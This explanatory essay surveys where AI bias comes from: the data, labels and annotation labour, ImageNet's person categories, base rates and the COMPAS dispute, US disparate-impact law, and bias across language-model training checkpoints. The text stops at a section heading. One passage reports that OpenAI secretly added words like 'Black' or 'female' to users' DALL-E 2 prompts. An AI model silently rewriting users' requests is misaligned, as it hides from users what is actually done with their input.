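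In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) define bias amplification in terms of the gap in error between two groups. They divide the gap when one model serves both groups by the gap when each group has its own model. A result above 1 means that sharing a model widens the gap. They show mathematically that this can happen even when the groups are the same size and the data contains no misleading correlations. Stopping training early or adjusting the regularization penalty can help. Their equations cover simplified, linear models, and they acknowledge that other networks may amplify bias differently.

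### Rare groups and compressed models

Companies often compress a trained model so it runs faster or fits on a phone. One method, pruning, deletes the model's least important connections. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker and colleagues pruned models that identified blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but errors rose disproportionately for groups with few examples in the data. A company that checks only average accuracy could miss this increase.

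Compression doesn't always increase bias substantially. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), Iofinova and colleagues removed more than 90% of some models' connections without a substantial increase, though bias grew when they removed more.

Hooker also identifies how long to train and whether to use differential privacy as choices that can affect under-represented groups. Differential privacy protects people in the data by limiting how much a model can learn from any one example. This limit can most hurt groups with few examples.

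### Bias in groups of language models

*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) found little detectable bias in current language models on an existing test, but found that when several models were linked together, their answers became more extreme with each round. This happened even when the same model filled every position, so differences in training data between the models can't explain it.

The data still matters in such systems. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had five language models predict whether students would pass a course, with instructions that favoured one sex. In the mathematics data, where female students passed more often, instructions favouring women produced an average bias score of 0.246, compared with 0.095 for instructions favouring men. In the Portuguese data, where male students passed more often, instructions favouring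 men had the larger effect.

### Whether the target is part of the data

People who count labels as data can cite the health-care case as evidence that bias comes from data. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their remedy as changing "the data we feed the algorithm", meaning its labels. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the word "data" includes labels.

But the two descriptions suggest different remedies. The hospital already had records of both cost and illness, so collecting more patients' data or correcting errors in the cost figures would not have helped. Somebody had to notice that the algorithm was predicting cost when it should have been predicting illness. Klingemann changed the search, and Hall and colleagues changed the penalty, without altering the examples or the labels.

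Sometimes a system produces biased outcomes even though its data have no faults. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned online pupils to classes in alphabetical order by surname in 2020. The surnames were all correct, but the boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons.

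Stinson also separates where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. Finding a bias in the data does not show whether the people who collected it were careless, and good intentions do not make a model unbiased. Some of LeCun's critics were really objecting to his view of responsibility. The computer scientist Charles Isbell said that blaming data takes responsibility away from the people who design algorithms.

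In the health-care case, responsibility extends well beyond one company. Costs were readily available in insurance claims, and predicting them was standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

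## The view that bias comes from who makes and owns the data

Some researchers think AI bias typically arises because the people who commission and own the data decide what it records, and a model trained on that data reflects their priorities. In health care, for example, those who pay for care have good reason to want to predict its cost, so the standard algorithms predicted cost, and patients had no say in that choice.

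### An argument about power

*Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (Miceli, Posada and Yang, 2021) begins with a case from 2015. Facebook required people to use their real names, and its software cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans because it did not recognise their names as real. Someone who blames skewed data would add more Indigenous names to the training set. Miceli and colleagues accept that this is "not wrong", but they say it leaves out who decides what counts as a real name and whether Facebook needs a real-name policy.

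Miceli and colleagues mainly object to research that blames biased labels on annotators' personal opinions and looks for ways to correct them. That research assumes annotators are free to use their own judgement. According to Miceli and colleagues, in practice the client decides the categories, the annotation company makes sure its workers apply them, and a worker who ignores the instructions may lose access to the platform. If the categories are bad, correcting the workers only makes the labels match those categories more closely.

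Many annotators can't afford to lose the work. Melba, a retired Venezuelan whom the researchers interviewed, had a monthly pension worth about one US dollar. Juan, also from Venezuela, earned about as much from annotation as he would have from harvest work in Colombia, but could stay with his family. The Argentine annotators earned little but said they were proud of their work. For many, it was a first desk job, and their families had done unlicensed cleaning or construction work for generations.

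Miceli and colleagues concede that removing bias from a system sometimes reduces harm, but they ask who decides that the bias is gone and who benefits. Face recognition that works equally well on everyone could still help an oppressive government track people.

### Inside two annotation companies

Much of the evidence for this argument comes from fieldwork that Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) describe in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. In the summer of 2019 they spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients and recruit from poor or vulnerable groups. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum. The other, in Sofia, had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East and were paid by the picture or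 the label.

The researchers watched projects, took part in some of the work and conducted 24 interviews. They spoke to the annotators and their managers, as well as managers at larger annotation companies and staff at a Berlin company that uses labelled images. They then sorted their transcripts and notes into recurring themes.

One project in Sofia shows how a client's categories end up in a dataset. The client, a local company, wanted training data for face recognition on mobile phones. It emailed short instructions to draw a box around each face and record the person's sex, age band and ethnicity. Sex had to be male or female, and ethnicity had to be Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". None of these categories covered people from the Middle East, where about 98% of the workers at the Sofia company labelling the images came from, and the only label for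 a Black Nigerian was "Afroamerican".

Ali, an annotator who also managed the project, briefed the others and checked their boxes. He said nobody had asked him a question about it. When the interviewer doubted that anyone could tell from a photograph whether a person was over 65, Ali zoomed in on the skin around the eyes and said, "Everything is clear!" The founder, Eva, did the final quality check. She said that if her team was unsure of a label, they would ask the client and "usually obey everything that they say". She did not know where the pictures came from or whether the people in them knew about the project. The client's seven ethnicity categories therefore went into the dataset, and nobody who handled them had challenged them.

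Eva called the project one of her most "controversial", but doubted clients would spend time or money on such concerns. An intern at the company thought clients preferred a supplier who "doesn't ask too many questions".

In one project, a prospective client gave annotators in Buenos Aires video of a petrol station and let them invent their own categories of vehicle. The extra freedom made surprisingly little difference. The annotators still worried about what the client wanted, and a quality analyst said the team tried to guess what it would value most. A reviewer remembered being certain of her interpretation in an earlier project until the client rejected it, when she concluded that she had been wrong all along. When the researchers asked people at the various companies what "quality" meant, their answers amounted to doing what the client expects.

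The fieldwork is good evidence about who chooses the categories, because the client's instructions are written down. It is weaker evidence about what the annotators thought. Eva proposed the interviewees in Sofia, and most of them spoke limited English, so they may have had doubts they didn't express. The researchers also chose the companies partly because they expected tensions over power. They did not test any model trained on the labels.

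### ImageNet's person categories

ImageNet shows the same process on a much larger scale, and outsiders can inspect the results. Researchers usually use the name for a set of 1.2 million photographs, but the full collection has 14 million. They are sorted into 21,841 categories, 2,832 of which describe people.

The academics who built ImageNet in 2009 took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling in 1985. For each noun, the team downloaded pictures from search engines. It then hired more than 50,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to check over 160 million candidate pictures. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes the task. A worker saw one category, its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on the pictures that matched, but had no way to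 reject the category itself.

Yang and colleagues, who include two of ImageNet's creators, say the original team removed any word that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive but missed many other offensive words. The checking process also favoured stereotypes. For example, the category "Bahamian" mostly contained people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines returned the most distinctive pictures, and Yang and colleagues explain that workers could agree only on those.

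In 2019 the researcher Crawford and the artist Paglen drew wide attention to these categories. *Excavating AI* describes a child in sunglasses whom ImageNet labelled a "failure" and "loser", a young man with a beer labelled an "alcoholic", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labelled a "snob". ImageNet also had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, though their rank isn't visible in a photograph. Crawford and Paglen trained a model on the person categories and let people upload photographs to see how it labelled them. They argue that deleting the insults would not solve the problem, because people can't tell from a photograph whether someone is a debtor or a failure, and someone still has to decide what each picture means.

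In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) list six large image collections, including ImageNet, in which nobody had agreed to appear. ImageNet included pictures of women on beaches, taken without their consent. Prabhu and Birhane could identify some of these women, including teachers and professors, with a reverse image search. They also found racial slurs among the categories of 80 Million Tiny Images, which, like ImageNet, took its labels from WordNet. Its creators withdrew the collection after the press reported the findings.

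ImageNet's maintainers had begun their own review in September 2018 and stopped downloads of the full collection the following January. Twelve graduate students marked 1,593 of the person categories as offensive or sensitive. Paid workers then rated how easily each of the other 1,239 called up a mental image, and only 158 scored at least 4 out of 5. The Art Newspaper (2019) quoted Crawford and Paglen's response to the planned removals. They applauded the "first step" but doubted that technical fixes would resolve the deeper issues.

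The maintainers released a reduced version of ImageNet in 2021. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, confirm that it kept 158 person categories, but found that 25,593 pictures from the deleted categories remained under other labels. The remaining "rapper" category showed only Black men. They also checked which version developers had used to train 65 publicly available models. Twenty of the models were newer than the 2021 release, but only one of them had used it. The others used the 2011 version or copies made by Google and Microsoft, and the maintainers had no control over copies held by others.

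ImageNet supports the claim that the people who label images have little say in what the labels are. It is weaker evidence that commercial interests cause bias, since academics built it and gave it away for non-commercial use. The insulting labels seem to have come from copying a dictionary without enough checking. The subset of 1,000 categories that most researchers use has only three for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A model trained only on that subset would not have learned the insulting labels. Luccioni and Crawford could not tell how many commercial systems had used the full collection.

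### Why companies take pictures without asking and send labelling abroad

Asking people for permission to use their photographs is slow. ImageNet's person categories contained about 1.2 million pictures. At one minute per request, one employee would need almost ten years to ask about all of them, and many people would refuse or never reply. A program can download the pictures without asking anyone. The people in the photographs are the ones who lose privacy, so the loss does not appear in the collector's budget.

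Collectors have often relied on Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a photograph. Prabhu and Birhane point out that these licences cover copyright and don't show whether the person in the picture agreed to help train AI. Luccioni and Crawford mention a collection called Casual Conversations, whose makers asked participants for their consent and paid them. Participants gave their own age and gender, so annotators didn't have to guess ages from appearance.

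Labelling is easy to send abroad because an annotator needs little more than a computer and a set of instructions. The annotators' wage in Buenos Aires was less than a quarter of the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour. Governments have also encouraged this work. China has set up labelling programmes to reduce rural poverty, and India's government praises labelling as a source of jobs in its national AI strategy.

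Annotators in jobs that look permanent also work under pressure. For *Whose AI Dream*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, many of them engineering graduates who hoped the work would lead to a career in AI. They had fixed salaries and benefits, but their contracts typically lasted 12 to 18 months. Once they could meet the daily target, their managers raised it. Clients wanted high-quality labels at low cost, and the companies met both demands by checking the annotators' work closely and expecting unpaid overtime.

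Speed targets discourage annotators from questioning a category, because annotators paid by the picture lose money when they stop to write to a manager. Agreement targets can also remove minority opinions. Suppose a fifth of annotators would recognise a phrase as an insult. If a company gives each phrase to three annotators and keeps the majority answer, it will record this one as an insult only about 10% of the time. If it also scores annotators on how often they agree with the majority, those who recognise the insult will look careless.

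When Yang and colleagues hired workers to rate ImageNet's categories, they included 20 questions with obvious answers and discarded all the ratings from anyone who did badly on them. Such checks catch people who click at random, but they work less well when the "right" answer is in dispute.

The client usually receives the finished data and decides who may see it. One client of the Sofia company wanted labelled pictures of damaged cars. It treated its list of labels as a trade secret and would not let the researchers publish it. Ali, who supervised that project as well, did not know what the labels were for. Google had trained models on a collection of more than 300 million images, but when Prabhu and Birhane wrote about it in 2020, outsiders could not inspect it.

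### Pay and expert annotators in 2026

Much labelling is still badly paid. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that underpaid Kenyan workers train AI systems, moderate content and do the work behind sex chatbots. Some are now campaigning for better conditions through the Data Labelers Association. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes American data workers who also face low wages, as well as unpaid training and time spent waiting for tasks.

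But AI companies now also hire lawyers, doctors and programmers to write and judge answers. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, which collects adverts from dozens of hiring platforms, showed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, shows that pay for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents ranged from $24 to $300 an hour across platforms. An advert on the site for a general data annotator, open to people in most countries, offered $6 to $10 an hour.

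Workers can earn less than the advertised rates, particularly if they spend unpaid hours on training or waiting. Expert workers are not always secure either. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), they include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other jobs.

The shift to hiring experts weakens part of the argument about power. A company that pays a doctor $100 an hour presumably wants the doctor's opinion, and a doctor with other work can risk objecting to a bad instruction. But the company still chooses which experts to hire and which of their answers to keep. Only 18% of the jobs on AITraining.jobs were open to applicants worldwide, so people in a few countries may be setting the standard for a good legal or medical answer.

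### Do clients want accurate labels?

One objection is that commercial clients have good reasons to want accurate data. A company that sells software for assessing damaged cars will lose customers if the software mistakes a scratch for a crushed door. Microsoft and IBM greatly reduced their systems' errors on darker-skinned women within months of learning about them, which suggests that companies can correct a bias when it threatens their reputation or sales.

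Miceli and colleagues would answer that accuracy is judged against categories that somebody chose. Annotators could apply the Sofia client's list of ethnicities perfectly and still describe a Nigerian as "Afroamerican". The health-care algorithm was biased because it accurately predicted cost rather than medical need. Clients have the strongest reason to correct errors that cost them money, and less reason to correct errors that harm someone who isn't a customer, such as a patient whom the algorithm passes over or a stranger in a photograph.

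### What would test the argument

The argument can also be hard to test. Most annotators in the fieldwork thought the labels were obvious and correct. Miceli and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of "symbolic power", the authority to make one's own way of classifying the world seem natural. On this explanation, an annotator's objection shows that the client is imposing its categories, and agreement shows that it has succeeded. Because the theory can explain either response, neither is strong evidence for it.

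Defenders can reply that many of their claims are easy to check. People wrote the instructions and settled the disagreements, and Miceli and colleagues want clients to keep records of both. They also want to study workplaces directly, because statistics on labels don't show why nobody complained. This is a good reply about who makes the decisions, but observing a workplace can't show whether those decisions make models more biased.

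Giving annotators more freedom might not reduce bias, because they have prejudices too. A dataset in which everybody used different categories would also be hard to learn from. Miceli and colleagues accept that standard categories are not harmful in themselves, and report that their interviewees found clear instructions helpful. They suggest treating disagreement among annotators as a sign that something may be wrong with the data, which does not require letting each annotator label as they please.

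An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could randomly assign annotators to groups and give every group the same pictures to label. Some groups would have to use the client's categories, while others could propose changes. Some would be paid per picture, while others would get a guaranteed wage that they would keep even if they objected. The researchers would then train the same model on each set of labels. If secure pay and a say in the categories produced less biased models, the results would strongly support the argument. If the models were equally biased, low pay would still be unfair to the workers, but it would not explain the bias. Existing studies of how annotators affect models cover parts of this question.

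Comparing datasets with different owners would also help test this view. If commercial interests are a main cause of bias, datasets from universities and charities should be less biased than company datasets made for the same task. ImageNet is a reason to doubt this, because it was distributed for free but had hundreds of offensive labels.

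## The view that models report differences already in the world

A model may give two groups different results because the groups differ in the outcome it predicts, even if nothing went wrong while people were making it. Women get breast cancer far more often than men, so an accurate model that predicts it should flag far more women, without being at fault. Explanations that blame the data, the design or the owners assume that something did go wrong.

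Someone can hold this view without thinking that the differences are natural or fair. Suppose decades of discrimination by employers have left one group poorer than another, and its members miss more loan payments as a result. A lender's model that predicts those missed payments did not cause them. If the lender has to approve both groups at the same rate, it must turn down some people who would have repaid or lend to some who will probably default, and a default hurts the borrower too. On this view, the better remedy is to change what made the group poorer.

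Ignoring a real difference can also be unfair. Courts across the US have used software called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, in Broward County, Florida, 47.5% of the women it rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who interprets a high-risk rating the same way for men and women will therefore overestimate the danger from women. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

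### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published *Machine Bias* in May 2016. The article focuses mainly on race and compares two people arrested for theft. COMPAS had rated Brisha Borden, who is Black, at high risk of reoffending and Vernon Prater, who is white, at low risk. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years in prison for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

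Two cases prove little, so the reporters also collected the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people assessed before trial and searched public records for new arrests in the next two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as "higher risk" because Northpointe wrote in its guide that supervising agencies take more interest in medium and high scores.

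| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk rating, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have a low-risk rating.

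Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants who received one were later arrested. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirms this and also finds that COMPAS was roughly calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Without calibration, a judge would have a reason to treat a score of 7 differently depending on the defendant's race.

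Both sides were right about the numbers, because they had divided the same people by different totals. COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to 805 Black defendants who were not arrested again. ProPublica's measure counts them as a share of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not arrested again, which is 45%. Northpointe's counts them as a share of the 2,174 Black defendants rated higher risk, which is 37%. For white defendants, the figures were 23% and 41%. COMPAS therefore looks much worse for Black defendants by ProPublica's measure and slightly worse for white defendants by Northpointe's.

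*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a significant mistake in assembling its data, which inflated the overall share of defendants who reoffended from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended but has little effect on the error rates behind ProPublica's accusation. The base rates of 51% and 39% in the table come from the uncorrected data and are probably too high.

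### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides completely while the base rates differed. The proof uses four quantities, which can be worked out for any group:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of the people flagged as high risk who reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
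- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags are a share PPV of all the flags, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false flags. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

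FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p is not, FPR generally has to differ. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people:

- With a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. It also flags 150 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%.
- With a base rate of 0.3, 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 210 of them. It also flags 90 of the 700 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 13%.

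Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher overall rate of reoffending.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the COMPAS gap came from base rates. If the software had had the same PPV and FNR for Black defendants as for white ones, its false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 38%, so base rates account for most of the difference between 23% and 45%. Most of the rest arises because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which meant flagging more Black defendants overall.

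Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions: scores should be calibrated within each group, the average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and the average score of people who do not reoffend should also be the same in both groups. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts every case perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

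Equal base rates make it possible for a tool to meet the conditions but do not guarantee that it will. A tool could meet them by giving everybody the base rate as their score, which would be useless to a judge. With yes-or-no flags, a tool can also equalize PPV and false positive rates when base rates differ. If every flag is correct, PPV is 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if the tool misses some reoffenders.

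The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so judges who estimate risk in their heads face the same conflict. It also means that a gap in error rates alone does not show that the training data or the design was at fault.

But the theorem is no defence when nearly perfect prediction is possible. Matching two faces doesn't require predicting anyone's future, and some face-recognition software makes almost no errors for any group. Differences in base rates could not have excused the companies whose products mislabelled a third of darker-skinned women.

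### What equal error rates would cost

Chouldechova calculated what it would take to give Black and white defendants in Broward County the same false positive rate while keeping a higher-risk rating equally reliable for both. The tool would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with the 28% it actually missed. A judge might otherwise have prevented some of the crimes committed by the people it missed.

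Letting the reliability of the rating vary a little between groups requires a much smaller sacrifice. A court could do this by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, and Chouldechova thinks accepting unequal reliability may be the best choice in at least some cases. But a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same score could then get different ratings because of their race, which many people would consider the more obvious kind of discrimination.

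How much an unequal error rate matters depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. If they get longer sentences, people who would not have reoffended will serve more time, on average, in the group with the higher false positive rate. Other programmes use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, so a false positive there may benefit the person flagged.

Black defendants' longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of previous offences and whether the charge was a misdemeanour, they were still 1.7 times as high. The remaining gap doesn't prove that COMPAS was faulty, since base rates may also differ among people with similar records.

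Calibration doesn't prove that a tool is fair. Imagine a tool that uses only a person's group, and gives everyone in one group a 50% risk and everyone in the other a 30% risk. If those are the true base rates, the tool is perfectly calibrated. A judge who detained everyone with a risk above 40% would jail everyone in the first group, even those with spotless records, and no one in the second. Northpointe's reply shows that scores did not have very different meanings for Black and white defendants, but it can't show that COMPAS made good use of the information it had about each person.

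### Arrests are not crimes

The main objection to the argument from base rates is that nobody observed those rates. COMPAS was supposed to predict new offences, but ProPublica could count only new arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people who seem not to have reoffended may have committed new offences without being arrested.

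This matters if the police catch one group more often. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups commit another crime, and the police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group but half in the other. The records will show base rates of 30% and 20%. A model that predicts arrests accurately will rate the first group as much riskier, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. It will also pass a calibration test, because the test uses the same arrest records. The health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness had the same problem.

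If Black and white defendants in Broward County had really reoffended at the same rate, the police would have had to catch Black reoffenders only about 1.3 times as often as white reoffenders to produce the recorded base rates.

Defenders of risk scores can answer that this shows only what might have happened. Policing could also distort the records in the opposite direction, if detectives solve fewer of the crimes committed in poor neighbourhoods. Arrests are probably a better guide to violent crime than to other crime, since police solve a larger share of it, and ProPublica found a similar racial gap in COMPAS's separate score for violence. But more than half of violent crimes went unsolved, so the error could still be large.

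Better records would not remove the conflict between the measures either. The same formula would apply to the corrected figures unless the true rates turned out to be equal or a tool could predict almost perfectly. If courts stopped using the software, judges would still rely on arrest records. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgement, and warns against abandoning them because of bad headlines.

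The argument from base rates is therefore a strong one against treating unequal error rates as proof of a faulty model. It is a much weaker defence of a particular model, because the model's defenders need to show that the recorded difference is real. In the health-care case, researchers could compare costs with medical records of illness, but the COMPAS data had no second measure of crime, such as a survey asking people about offences that never led to an arrest.

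### The argument in American employment law

Courts applying American employment law also have to decide how much an unequal outcome proves. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required workers to have a high-school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The court ruled that they violated Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

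Congress wrote this kind of liability into the Act in 1991. A case that gets far enough now has three steps:

1. The worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

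The statute therefore already allows for differences between groups. An employer whose test produces unequal results can win by showing that the test measures something the job requires. The current dispute is over how hard it should be to show this, and whether the government should bring such cases at all.

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). That December, the Justice Department removed parts of its rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. It argued that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination.

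The Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026, in the memo on the government's guidelines for employee selection. The memo mainly argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers into the racial discrimination that the Constitution forbids. An employer worried about liability can protect itself by adjusting its results, which means making decisions because of race. The memo's example is New Haven, Connecticut, whose fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The memo also argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers are never safe from liability.

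New Haven is an imperfect example because existing law already prohibited what the city did. The firefighters who lost their promotions sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for them because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges the ruling but argues that the city's behaviour shows how strong the incentive is, even when an employer is not liable.

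The memo concludes that disparate impact should serve only to expose practices that are likely to hide intentional discrimination. It would limit liability in three ways:

- An employer would need only a rational business reason for a practice. Courts would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are related to the job.
- A worker would have to prove that the specific practice caused the difference, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
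- A worker would also have to prove that an alternative would work just as well for the employer, including in what it costs.

The government presents this as a gain for fairness. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a Justice Department press release that businesses could now hire based on performance. The memo does not rule out using statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and it takes no position on age discrimination, which a different statute covers.

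Opponents object that the Office of Legal Counsel is rewriting a law that Congress settled. The National Women's Law Center (2026) argues that the memo ignores more than fifty years of civil rights law and what Congress intended in 1991, and that its changes would make it easier for employers to exclude capable workers. The law's history gives this objection some support. In 1989 the Supreme Court required workers to prove that a practice was unjustified, and Congress responded by shifting that burden to employers.

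The memo includes high-school graduation in its list of requirements that courts should presume to be job-related, though it was one of the requirements the court rejected in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the court did not base its ruling on intent. It wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

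The government's reading could still win in court. The Supreme Court warned in a 2015 housing case that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel wants the same approach for employment.

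For now, employers can still be liable under Title VII, because the memo does not bind the courts. In *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the memo's arguments in future cases. Former leaders of government agencies have called the memo a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

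The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has kept withdrawing older guidance. On 28 October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records, with immediate effect. It added that employers could keep lawful practices they had adopted because of the guidance.

National Law Review reports, however, that some states have recently acted to strengthen disparate-impact claims under their own laws, which the federal memo does not affect. An employer could therefore face a state claim over a hiring tool that no federal agency would challenge.

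Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how this leaves employers unsure whether to keep checking their hiring tests for unequal results. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that the federal guidelines bring race into almost every employment decision, because an employer often can't know whether a test has an adverse impact until it compares the groups' results. But an employer that stops comparing them may not learn of a disparity until a rejected applicant sues.

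## When in its training a language model becomes biased

If a language model's biases come from its pretraining text, its developers may have to change that text. If post-training creates the biases or can remove them, the developers can instead correct the model after pretraining, which takes far less data and computing.

Developers usually try to correct the model afterwards. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) compare these developers to film crews who leave problems for the editors. The paper's example is DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that drew mostly white men when users asked for a CEO. OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests, which made the pictures more varied but did not change the model.

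### Testing a model as it learns

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints for stereotypes. Many came from OLMo 2 or from Pythia, an older family of open models that the research group EleutherAI built for studying training.

The researchers used two existing tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which consist of paired sentences. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype, and the other changes a word or two to reverse it. For example, "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" is paired with the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy".

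A language model gives every sentence a probability. Longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities simply because they contain more words, so Yahia and colleagues took the logarithm of each probability and divided it by the sentence's length. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence comes out ahead:

bias score = (pairs where log P(stereotype) / length > log P(reversal) / length) / (all pairs)

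The table gives the smallest OLMo 2 model's scores on the 1,677 pairs in CrowS-Pairs. A step is one update of the model's internal numbers. A model that chose at random would score about 50%.

| Point in training | All pairs (%) | Gender (%) | Race (%) | Religion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 20.7 |
| Step 10,000 | 54.9 | 59.7 | 55.5 | 34.2 |
| Step 130,000 | 58.1 | 63.4 | 58.5 | 43.2 |
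| End of main pretraining (step 1,907,359) | 59.7 | 64.7 | 59.4 | 43.2 |
| After extra training on selected text | 59.7 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| After post-training | 59.7 | 65.6 | 56.3 | 44.1 |

The score rose fastest in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pretraining, and Yahia and colleagues treat this as the period when the model acquired its bias. Nearly two-thirds of the rise had happened by step 10,000. They found a similar early rise in the larger OLMo 2 models and in Pythia. Although the first 130,000 steps were a small share of pretraining, they still covered a great deal of text, roughly 270 billion tokens.

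The first row of the table shows that the model scored 21% on religion before it had been trained on any text. Something about the test sentences, such as their length, must have lowered the score, so 50% isn't a reliable neutral point. The two tests also give conflicting results on religion. Twenty-five other models of about the same size averaged 44% on the religious pairs in CrowS-Pairs, which suggests a slight lean against stereotypes, and 64% on those in StereoSet, which suggests a clear lean towards them. The change in a model's score during training is therefore more informative than the score itself.

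### Stereotypes as word associations

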